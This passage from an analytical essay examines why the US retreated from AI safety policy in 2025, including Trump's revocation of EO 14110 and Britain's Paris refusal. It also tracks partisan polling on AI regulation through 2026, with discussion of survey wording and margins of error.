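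The remaining explanation is that the revocation was routine. New presidents often cancel their predecessors' work, and White House records show that Trump revoked EO 14110 in the same document as 77 other Biden-era actions. Some of those were plainly administrative. Twelve of the 78 set out which officials would run an agency if its head were absent, and Biden had signed all twelve on the same day in January 2025. In three other orders, Biden had revoked earlier presidential actions.

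On his first day, Trump revoked about two in five of Biden's executive orders. Orders are numbered in sequence, and Biden's run from 13985 to at least 14143, the latest on Trump's list. Biden had therefore signed at least 159, of which the list revokes 67. Trump also asked his advisers for more candidates within 45 days, and the share rose when he later signed *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. But most of Biden's orders survived the first day, so putting an order on the list required some kind of choice.

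Trump signed an order on AI research in 2019 and another on the government's use of "trustworthy" AI near the end of his first term, and Biden kept both. This is only one precedent, and neither order placed duties on private companies, but it shows that a new president doesn't have to cancel his predecessor's AI orders. The routine practice of revoking a predecessor's orders therefore explains the date and form of the 2025 revocation better than it explains why Trump singled out Biden's AI order in 2023.

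### The objection from hostility to Biden

A serious objection to blaming the administration's priorities for the retreat is that a divided public made it possible, even though voters agreed about AI.

Voters can dislike the other party intensely without having opposed views on AI. A president whose supporters dislike his predecessor can please them by canceling the predecessor's work in bulk, even if they don't know what is in it. Some of those supporters might tell a pollster they favor testing AI models, but they are unlikely to notice that the testing rule has gone. If they do notice, they may think of it as Biden's rule and be glad. Voters who would object mostly belong to the other party and were not going to support the president anyway, so he can drop a popular policy without the usual loss of support. Partisan hostility would therefore put at risk any commitment the public associates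 with one party's president, even if voters never disagree about the commitment itself.

If this is right, the agreement between Republicans and Democrats on AI shows only that the retreat did not require polarization on AI specifically. The retreat could still have depended on partisan division among voters, and that division could still have influenced leaders.

The revoking order fits the objection. Trump began it by condemning the previous administration for "deeply unpopular" and "radical" practices, then listed the 78 actions without giving a reason for each. One of them was Biden's 2022 order on lowering prescription drug costs, an aim that few voters in either party would oppose. If Trump could revoke an order with that title and expect his supporters to approve of the whole list, revoking an order on AI carried little political risk.

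Hostility to Biden does not explain all three decisions. The Paris statement was a French text. Its language on diversity and the environment may have reminded American officials of Democratic policies, but that would be hostility to a set of ideas rather than to "anything of Biden's". Trump also did not cancel all of Biden's work on AI at once. Biden's order on building data centers on federal land suited Trump's own plans for more data centers and energy, and he left it in force until July 2025, when he revoked it in his own order on faster data center permits.

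The objection also makes two separate claims, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. The first is that Trump revoked the order because it was Biden's. The second, which is harder to dismiss, is that revoking it was politically safe because it was Biden's. Trump might have sincerely wanted lighter rules on AI and still have relied on his supporters' dislike of Biden to avoid a backlash.

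Several kinds of evidence would help to separate hostility from a change of priorities on AI:

| Evidence | If hostility to Biden was decisive | If priorities on AI were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI policies that suited Trump's aims | Trump cancels them too | Trump keeps them |
| AI safety measures with no link to Biden | Trump leaves them alone | Trump weakens them too |
| Republican voters' views of the reporting duty | Support drops sharply when a pollster names Biden | Biden's name makes little difference |
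| Advice from the aides who compiled the list | Little discussion of what the AI order did | Specific arguments against the AI order |

Trump kept Biden's data center order for six months, then revoked it while pursuing much the same aim, which is mixed evidence of his motive. He may have liked the policy but not Biden's name on it, or he may simply have wanted to build faster. Trump's own earlier AI orders are no better as a test. O'Brien and Parvini noted that the 2019 order was still in force in January 2025, but it dealt mainly with research and development, so a president who wanted lighter rules for companies had no reason to revoke it. A fairer comparison would be a Republican measure that required companies to report on their models. Trump's return to model testing in 2026 comes closer to that, since he could no longer dismiss the policy as Biden's. Records of his aides' advice would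 be the most direct evidence of motive, but presidential papers usually stay closed for years.

Republican voters may not have punished Trump for the 2025 revocation because they disliked Biden, or because they didn't vote on AI. One test would be a president dropping an AI commitment made by a predecessor from his own party. He could do so just as safely if voters didn't vote on AI, but would have to be more careful if dislike of Biden had protected Trump. The 2025 revocation doesn't show which explanation is right, because the order came from the other party and AI was a minor issue.

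### Britain's refusal

Britain's center-left Labour government also declined to sign in Paris, a decision that American party politics cannot directly explain. Its public reasons were nearly the opposite of the reported American ones. The United States wanted less about global governance, while a British spokesperson wanted more "practical clarity" on the subject, in addition to the complaint about national security. The government said it agreed with much of the statement, and it signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity (BBC).

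Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted the government's explanation, telling the BBC it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Another explanation is that Britain did not want to oppose Washington. On the Monday of the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology minister, called the United States an "unignorable force" and said Britain was still negotiating, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. By then the American objections were public. On Tuesday, after the refusal, the prime minister's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

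That denial is hard to reconcile with the previous day's news. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports that the British government did not want to oppose the United States, the leading AI power, and saw little point in a declaration without it. Tasioulas and colleagues see two motives: a wish to align with Washington and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the refusal was widely considered an about-face because Labour had earlier planned to regulate AI.

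On any of these accounts, ministers made the decision for reasons of diplomacy, security or regulation, and no British party had to turn its voters against AI safety first. This somewhat supports the idea that leaders' priorities are enough to change policy. If Britain was following Washington, it also means a change of priorities in one government can spread to another. The comparison is limited, though, because the statement contained so little about safety that Britain gave up almost nothing on safety by refusing it.

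Britain's denial also shows a general problem with using official statements as evidence. A government would have had reason to say it was acting in the national interest whether that was true or it had simply followed Washington. Trump, likewise, could have talked about free speech and innovation because he believed in them, because they helped him raise money, or because they sounded better to voters than a favor to investors. Statements and reported meetings can establish who asked for a decision and who had the power to make it. They are much weaker evidence of whether Trump would have decided differently without the donors, or about an order signed by another Republican.

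## Surveys up to 2025: how far apart the parties' voters were

Pollsters asked voters about AI many times between 2021 and 2025, so voters' opinions are easier to establish than Trump's motives. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about AI itself, but they agreed less when a question was about Biden's order, a federal agency or the government in office.

### Biden's order, with and without his name

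The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* describes an online poll of 1,132 registered voters in October 2023. The institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, found that 69 percent of voters supported EO 14110 and 15 percent opposed it. Support was 64 percent among Republicans and 65 percent among independents. If the poll included about equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, nearly 80 percent of Democrats supported the order, about 14 points more than Republicans. Trump had not yet promised to cancel the order.

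In November the polling company Ipsos asked about each part of the order separately. More than 70 percent of each party supported developing standards to test whether AI systems are safe, according to Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*. Equally large majorities wanted guidance to prevent AI from discriminating against people in housing and other federal programs. Most Republicans supported this guidance when Ipsos described it, though it was probably one of the "leftwing" parts of the order that the Republican platform later attacked. The parties differed clearly on one item, more federal money for AI research, which 60 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported.

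AIPI asked about repeal in July 2024, the month the Republican Party put Trump's pledge in its platform. Robertson (2024), in the Politico newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reports that 43 percent of Republicans wanted to repeal the order, 20 points more than the share of Democrats who did. But the two sides were much closer when the poll asked nearly 1,000 respondents to choose among three approaches to AI for a second Trump administration. Among Trump voters, 31 percent wanted the strictest possible rules, as did 30 percent of Biden voters. Another 44 percent of Trump voters and 35 percent of Biden voters preferred to remove barriers to AI but add regulations to keep it safe. Only 3 percent of Trump voters and 5 percent of Biden voters wanted to remove all regulations.

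Although 43 percent of Republicans wanted Biden's order repealed, almost no Trump voters wanted AI to be free of rules. Biden's name probably explains part of the difference. But a voter could also consistently want to repeal the order and replace it with something else, as the platform proposed, and the most popular approach among Trump voters fits that view well. The order also covered far more than safety. In addition, the question about approaches asked what Trump should do, which may have made strict rules more acceptable to his supporters.

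A clean test would describe the same rule to two randomly chosen groups and mention Biden to only one. Without such a test, the best comparison is between the polls of October 2023 and July 2024. In the first, 36 percent of Republicans opposed Biden's order or had no opinion. In the second, 43 percent favored repealing it, 7 points more than if everyone in that 36 percent had wanted repeal. Some Republicans may therefore have turned against the order after Trump did. But each poll reached only a few hundred Republicans, so sampling error could explain a difference of about that size, and the two polls asked different questions.

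Republican voters did not share all of their leaders' views on AI. Robertson writes that Vance argued openly released models were a remedy for political bias in AI, but only 31 percent of Trump voters agreed. Trump had complained that environmental rules would hold back the power supply AI needs. A third of his voters wanted to ease regulation of power generation for AI, and slightly more opposed it.

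Trump revoked EO 14110 during AIPI's next relevant poll, which ran from January 19 to 21, 2025. AIPI described the AI Safety Institute, also created under Biden, without mentioning him, and asked whether Congress should authorize it by law so that it would survive a change of administration. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said yes.

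Most of that 15-point gap reflects greater uncertainty among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that 14 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats were opposed, while 38 percent and 26 percent, respectively, were not sure. Republicans therefore hesitated over a real federal agency even when they were not told which president had created it. Some of the 20-point gap on repeal may likewise reflect wariness of the federal government rather than dislike of Biden.

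### Concern about AI from 2021 to 2025

The Pew Research Center has the longest series of comparable answers. Pew tells respondents that AI programs "learn tasks that humans typically do", as quoted in the magazine Strategic Finance, and asks whether the programs' increased use in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult could be selected. It surveyed 10,260 people in 2021, 11,201 in 2023 and 5,023 in June 2025.

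The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 46 | 31 | 37 |
| July–August 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew (2025), which reports a gap of about 15 points that year. The Republican figure for 2023 comes from Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, and the totals come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

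Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, so the gap between them stayed nearly the same. After 2023, Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5, so the gap disappeared while the national total barely changed.

The near-tie of June 2025 alone therefore does not establish that the parties' voters had settled on a shared view. Their levels of concern had been converging, and could either stay close or cross and move apart again. If the trend from 2023 to 2025 had continued at the same pace, Democrats would have been about 8 points more concerned than Republicans by the middle of 2026. Opinion may not have followed that trend, but later polls can check whether it did.

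Surveys two years apart also leave it unclear when Republicans began to worry less about AI. In April 2024 the sociologist Jason Jones began a smaller but much more frequent survey, asking 11 Americans a day how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, since updated) found that average Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed higher.

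That was the month after the election and before any of the three decisions in the retreat, so the retreat cannot have started the change. Jones suggests that people may favor a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the federal government. He also wonders whether Elon Musk's growing association with AI put Democrats off. He recommends watching the gap closely because AI could become politicized, as climate science did.

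Jones's monthly figures are rough because eleven people a day is only about 330 a month, split between parties, and all of them are volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. But Jones and Pew asked different questions of different kinds of samples, and both found Republicans warming to AI relative to Democrats.

### Rules, and the government that would enforce them

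In August 2024, before Trump returned to office, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Republicans had also been somewhat warier of regulation a year earlier, when 39 percent of them and a quarter of Democrats expected it to go too far, Governing reported.

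A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (*Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI*, 2025). YouGov surveyed 1,000 people for the poll between April 4 and 9, 2025, less than three months after the revocation.

In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind". Party made no significant difference in their poll after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. The political scientists had expected a partisan divide, because the parties usually disagree about regulating business.

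That claim is slightly too strong. A 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error when each party has a few hundred respondents. Ideology also overlaps heavily with party in the United States, so adjusting for it removes much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The adjusted result means that calling oneself a Republican makes little difference to a person's answer once ideology is taken into account. The two parties' voters probably still differed overall, though majorities of both wanted strict rules.

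Quinnipiac University polled 1,562 adults by telephone in almost the same week, from April 3 to 7, and found a much wider gap between the parties. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 69 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Voice of the People's poll collection, *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the figure at 83 percent among Democrats and 57 percent among Republicans.

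The most likely reason for the difference is the wording. The Massachusetts question was about what the government should do, while Quinnipiac asked people to judge what the government, then led by Trump, was doing. A Democrat who knew nothing about AI policy could still assume that Trump was neglecting it, and a Republican who wanted strict rules could assume that he was handling it adequately.

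In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, reported by Anderson and Bishop, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Distrust stood at 38 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats. When Pew asked about the government's ability to regulate AI in August 2024, with Biden in office, 70 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in it, compared with 54 percent of Democrats.

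Pew worded the two questions differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but a fall of 32 points among Republicans is too large for the wording alone to explain. The government had become no better equipped to regulate AI in those months, and had just abolished the one reporting duty it placed on developers. But the president had changed, so the 18-point gap in trust probably reflects feelings about Trump more than disagreement over AI rules.

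If that is right, Republicans might have become more willing to accept regulation once their own party would be in charge of it. One pair of surveys suggests that they did. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people and shows them arguments from both sides before asking their opinion. In early 2024 it asked about requiring AI programs used for important decisions, such as loans, hiring and medical care, to pass a test before release. Among Democrats, 88 percent supported the proposal, as did 76 percent of Republicans.

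The researchers repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, days after the White House published its action plan. This time 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported the tests, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Republican support for requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained such programs rose from 67 to 77 percent, while Democratic support fell from 81 to 76 percent.

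The testing proposal came from a bill by Democratic senator Ron Wyden, but the description respondents read did not mention him. It also covered everyday decisions rather than the largest models, so it only loosely resembles the duty in EO 14110. Even so, Republican voters moved toward mandatory testing while their president was moving away from it. Either they had not noticed his position or it did not matter to them.

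### Comparison with long-divided issues

Whether a gap of 10 or 15 points is large depends on how far apart the parties' voters are on other issues. For comparison, another of Trump's orders of January 20, 2025 sought to end automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. In a poll that month, reported in Springfield News-Sun's *Do US adults support Trump's Day 1 actions?*, about half of Republicans and one in ten Democrats favored ending birthright citizenship.

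| Question | Date | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers safety mandates to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | January 2025 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025 | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| Wants strict regulation of AI (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| Wants Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute (AI Policy Institute) | January 2025 | 48 | 63 | 15 |
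| Trusts the US to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | March 2025 | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Thinks the government is not doing enough on AI (Voice of the People) | April 2025 | 57 | 83 | 26 |
| Wants to end birthright citizenship (Springfield News-Sun) | January 2025 | about 50 | about 10 | about 40 |

Later in 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then what worried them more about regulating business in general. Because the same people answered both questions, differences between samples don't affect the comparison. In the group's *National AI Toplines* (2025), the parties' voters were about 9 points apart on AI and 34 to 40 points apart on business, depending on the answer.

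Many Republicans who generally dislike regulation therefore made an exception for AI. They may have thought AI was unusually dangerous, or they may not yet have connected it with their general views about business. In the second case, the agreement between the parties' voters would be fragile, because a politician could make the connection for them.

Climate change, which campaigners such as de Simone cite as a warning, is one of the issues that have long divided the parties' voters. Before 2026, no poll question about the content of AI policy had divided them in that way. The widest gap on AI in the table, 26 points, comes from a question on which respondents were also judging Trump.

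### Sponsors, wording and weak opinions

AIPI sponsored many of these polls, and its wording often favored the answer it campaigns for. In the June 2024 poll, three-quarters of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach", which was described in the question as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, TIME reported. The alternative was to move as fast as possible, which few people would choose when it seemed to make those tools easier for terrorists to get.

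The perfect agreement of January 2025 has the same flaw. AIPI told respondents that safety mandates would help to prevent bioweapons and cyberattacks, but mentioned no benefit of leaving developers unregulated and no drawback of the mandates. Answers also depended on the alternatives offered: 48 percent wanted to ban AI systems larger than existing ones when the only other option was no regulation, but 20 percent did when the other option was safety mandates.

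Leading questions raise support in both parties, so they distort total support more than the gap between the parties. But they can still hide a gap, because references to terrorists and China may raise support more among Republicans and bring their answers closer to those of Democrats.

Other polls suggest that the wording did not create the agreement out of nothing:

- AIPI itself asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies twice in January 2025. Support was 68 percent with no opposing argument and 64 percent after respondents read that the rules were burdensome and would deter innovation. Opposition rose from 9 to 15 percent.
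- In September 2023, 62 percent of Americans wanted the government to hire its own AI experts even after hearing an argument against big government, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy center. It found majorities in both parties for nearly all the policies it tested.
- The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, has no obvious interest in exaggerating worry about AI. Its poll with Rasmussen Reports in the spring of 2025 still found 72 percent of likely voters very or somewhat concerned (Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025)).

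A more serious weakness is that many respondents had barely thought about the subject. In the AIPI poll of January 2025, between 20 and 39 percent were unsure about each policy question. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* found in 2023 that, for each of eight uses of AI, between 35 and 49 percent of adults could not say whether AI was helping or hurting. In the Quinnipiac poll, 12 percent felt they knew a great deal about AI, and 54 percent did not know enough to say whether the people developing it represented their interests.

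Five days before the revocation, Gallup (2025) reported that nearly all Americans regularly used products containing AI, but almost two-thirds did not realize it. In the same study, large majorities in both parties said the government was at least partly responsible for dealing with AI's harms.

Voters do hold opinions like these, but they are unlikely to act on them. In another AIPI poll, 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, said they would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who took a hands-off approach (AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*). The question left out other issues, such as taxes or abortion, so it does not measure how much AI matters to voters when they choose a candidate. Voters had also not yet linked AI to either party's leader. When asked in the same poll whether Biden or Trump was more trustworthy on AI, they most often answered "don't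 know".

### Early 2025

When Trump revoked EO 14110, the public was not polarized over whether AI was worrying or whether its developers should follow safety rules, so step 2 of the argument about the retreat is sound on those points. Even if the leading questions are set aside, majorities in both parties supported strict regulation in the Massachusetts poll and mandatory testing in the Maryland surveys, where respondents had first read the case against testing.

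The order itself was more divisive, with a 20-point gap between the parties' voters on repeal. That is the same gap as between the two bowling clubs at 60 and 40, which had begun to sort but were hardly polarized. Most Republicans still did not ask for repeal, even in the month their party promised it. Jones's daily survey and Pew's series suggest that Republicans had begun to feel better about AI, relative to Democrats, before or around the time Trump took office.

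It is therefore fair to say that the public was not polarized in early 2025, but it was not united against the retreat either, because so many voters had no firm opinion. More than a third of Republicans could not say whether they wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, and probably few of them noticed when it was renamed that June.

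## Surveys of 2026: whether voters have divided since

If voters take their views from party leaders, the decisions of 2025 should have pushed Republicans and Democrats apart on AI. By the autumn of 2026, they had moved apart on some questions and hardly at all on others. Most polls that year found modest gaps between the parties' voters in what they thought of AI and what rules they wanted for it, but an enormous gap in how they judged Trump's handling of it.

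### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how confident they were in the government's ability to regulate AI, repeating a question from August 2024. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Republicans thus went from being 16 points more skeptical than Democrats to 13 points less skeptical.

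Polls with identical wording show a Republican shift of 9 points, compared with the 32 points that differently worded polls had suggested by March 2025. Either most of the 32 points came from the change in wording, or many Republicans gained confidence when Trump took office and then lost it. In both cases, most Republicans still doubted the government's ability to regulate AI after their party had been in power for a year.

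Democrats moved twice as far, probably because Trump's appointees would now write the rules.

Confidence in AI companies is a better sign of partisan sorting because the companies, unlike the White House, did not change hands in January 2025. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats doubted that US companies would develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats, though it was 59 percent among all adults both times.

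The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, found a similar change. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction. The newspaper wrote that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but in the same poll 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI in general had become more positive over the past year, as did 44 percent of Republicans.

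Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because the company would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Voters may be judging AI companies partly by how well they get along with Trump. But one company is weak evidence of a general pattern, and Anthropic has no earlier score for comparison because 2026 was its first year in the ranking.

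### Worry about AI itself

In June 2025, Pew's long-running question on AI found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned. If the trend up to then continued, Democrats would be ahead by about 8 points by the middle of 2026. When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 50 percent. But the results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) have no breakdown by party. The steady total does not show whether the parties have divided, since it also barely moved between 2023 and 2025, when a 13-point gap between them closed.

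The nearest substitute is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from the same month. In it, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. That 9-point gap is very close to the projection, but its margin of error is about 10 points because the poll had roughly 350 respondents in each party.

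Larger samples also show that Democrats are somewhat more pessimistic than Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked how AI would affect the country over the next ten years. In the summer of 2026, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026). The figures had been 45 and 38 percent in the spring, so the gap had not grown.

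A YouGov poll for The Economist found a much wider partisan gap. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is slightly wider than the 20-point gap between the bowling clubs when they had begun to sort.

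Part of the reason is that this figure counts only the strongest answer. In the AI Policy Institute poll, the party gap was also wider for "mostly concerned" (40 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans) than for all answers that were more concerned than excited. Many Republicans worry about AI, but they are less likely than Democrats to worry intensely. That is compatible with what the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) concluded from an October poll, that worries about AI "cross party lines". The difference in intensity is still real, and the YouGov result is the best evidence that some partisan sorting has begun on AI itself.

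It is much harder to say that the retreat caused this. Republicans had started to feel better about AI, relative to Democrats, by the end of 2024. Polls from 2026 could reflect that shift continuing, the effect of Trump's decisions, or both.

### The Annenberg panel

Most polls question new people each time, so a small change in the results may only mean the second sample was different. Annenberg mostly questioned the same people twice. It interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

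The pollster asked both times whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22.

Neither figure is exact, and the margin of error on a gap is larger than the one pollsters publish for a whole sample, because it combines the errors from two smaller groups. The summer sample contained 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. Its *design effect* was 1.67, which means that weighting and other features of the survey made the variance of its estimates 67 percent larger than in a simple random sample. For each party, the variance is the design effect times *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share who said "too little" and *n* is the number of respondents:

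- Democrats: 1.67 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 643 = 0.00042
- Republicans: 1.67 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 515 = 0.00079

The two variances add up to 0.00121, whose square root is 0.035. Multiplying that by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives 0.068, or about 7 points. The true gap was therefore probably between 15 and 29 points. It is almost certainly real, but the survey is too imprecise to show whether it is moderate or large.

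The same calculation for the spring, with 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans, also gives a margin of about 7 points. If the two samples were independent, the margin on the change in the gap would be about 10 points (the square root of 7² + 7²), but it is smaller because most of the respondents were the same people and their answers tended to persist. Annenberg published the correlation between a person's two answers for four questions, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. A correlation of that size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. A change of 2 points is well within that margin, so the panel gives no sign that the gap grew or shrank.

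The panel could detect rapid changes in opinion. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties did not widen.

Even so, four months is a short time to look for sorting, which took nearly two decades on abortion. Both waves also came after the retreat, so they contain no baseline. The best available baseline is Quinnipiac's April 2025 question, where the gap was 26 points, about the same as Annenberg's. The questions differ slightly, but if Trump's policy had been turning Republicans against regulation, the share of them who wanted more should have fallen from 57 percent. It was 58 percent in the summer of 2026.

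In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. concluded from the spring results that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". Majorities of both parties did want the government to do more, but Democrats were far more likely to want it. Part of that gap probably reflects Democrats' view of Trump, as with the Quinnipiac question.

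The figures for independents deserve less weight. Annenberg first reported that 72 percent of them said "too little" in the spring, but in August it reported 61 percent for the same survey. The figure probably fell because Annenberg changed who counted as independent. The original release, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), included 115 independents. The later report included 162 because it added people who had not given a party. The results for Democrats and Republicans stayed the same.

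### Particular rules

Democrats and Republicans generally differed less when pollsters described a specific rule than when they asked whether people wanted more regulation. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release. After reading one argument for the bill and one against, 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported it.

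In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Two polls from October compared people's wishes with the rules already in place:

- In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. The total had risen by 6 points since December 2025, to 66 percent.
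- A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter rules, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

The University of Massachusetts poll of April 2025 found a gap of 12 points on strict regulation. The gaps of 13 and 19 points in October 2026 are similar or somewhat wider, and the pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of change. In all three polls, most Republicans were on the same side as most Democrats.

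Democrats and Republicans differed more when the proposed rule was drastic. The AI Policy Institute also asked respondents to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones. Among Democrats, 73 percent chose the ban, compared with 56 percent of Republicans, a gap of 17 points. The gap was only 5 points when the alternative to no regulation was a set of mandatory safeguards.

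Democratic and Republican voters moved closer together on the government's AI testing center. In January 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to authorize it by law. In June 2026 the same pollster described the renamed center, CAISI, and asked about authorizing it. This time 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans were in favor, and the share of Republicans who were unsure had fallen from 38 to 16 percent.

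The question's wording had also changed, which may have contributed to the shift. For example, respondents now read that the center had reached agreements with major companies. But Democrats saw the same new wording and moved by only 4 points, while Republicans moved by 18. Each poll included a few hundred Republicans, so chance could account for some of this difference. The most natural explanation for the rest is that the center had become part of a Republican administration.

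That explanation makes Republican support for testing harder to interpret. By June 2026 the White House was considering a formal safety review for new models. When the pollster mentioned this in a question, 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats supported such a review. When the pollster described the tests that the federal government was already arranging with companies, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats were favorable. Some of those Republicans may have been following their leaders toward testing, so their answers are not good evidence that they would resist leaders who moved away from it.

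Surveys taken before the White House changed course are easier to interpret. In one of them, Annenberg's spring wave, 53 percent of Republicans already thought the government had done too little. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that Trump voters in a May poll were more optimistic than Harris voters about AI and the administration's plans, but still skeptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's action plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation.

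### Trump's handling of AI

On September 15 and 16, 2026, a pollster asked 1,007 likely voters about Trump and AI. The published results, *Trump and AI* (2026), do not name the pollster, but it was probably the AI Policy Institute. The layout and the description of the method match the institute's June results, including the phrase "fielded over web panels" and the use of attention checks in the weighting. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) uses the same phrase for a January survey that the institute says it conducted.

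In the September poll, 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points. Respondents were much closer on priorities, with 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans putting safety ahead of innovation.

Ninety-five percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's work as president, a gap of 72 points. Democrats' views of his AI policy therefore look much like their views of his presidency overall. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of how he handled AI, and 42 percent were not sure. The gap on AI is 36 points when measured by approval instead of disapproval, about half as large.

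Most Republicans also did not think Trump shared their preference. Only 28 percent believed he put safety first, while 42 percent believed he put innovation first. Since 73 percent wanted safety first themselves, at least 15 percent of Republicans must have wanted safety first and thought Trump preferred innovation. Dislike of the other party or indifference to the subject could explain why so few of them disapproved.

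In the spring, Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump had on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

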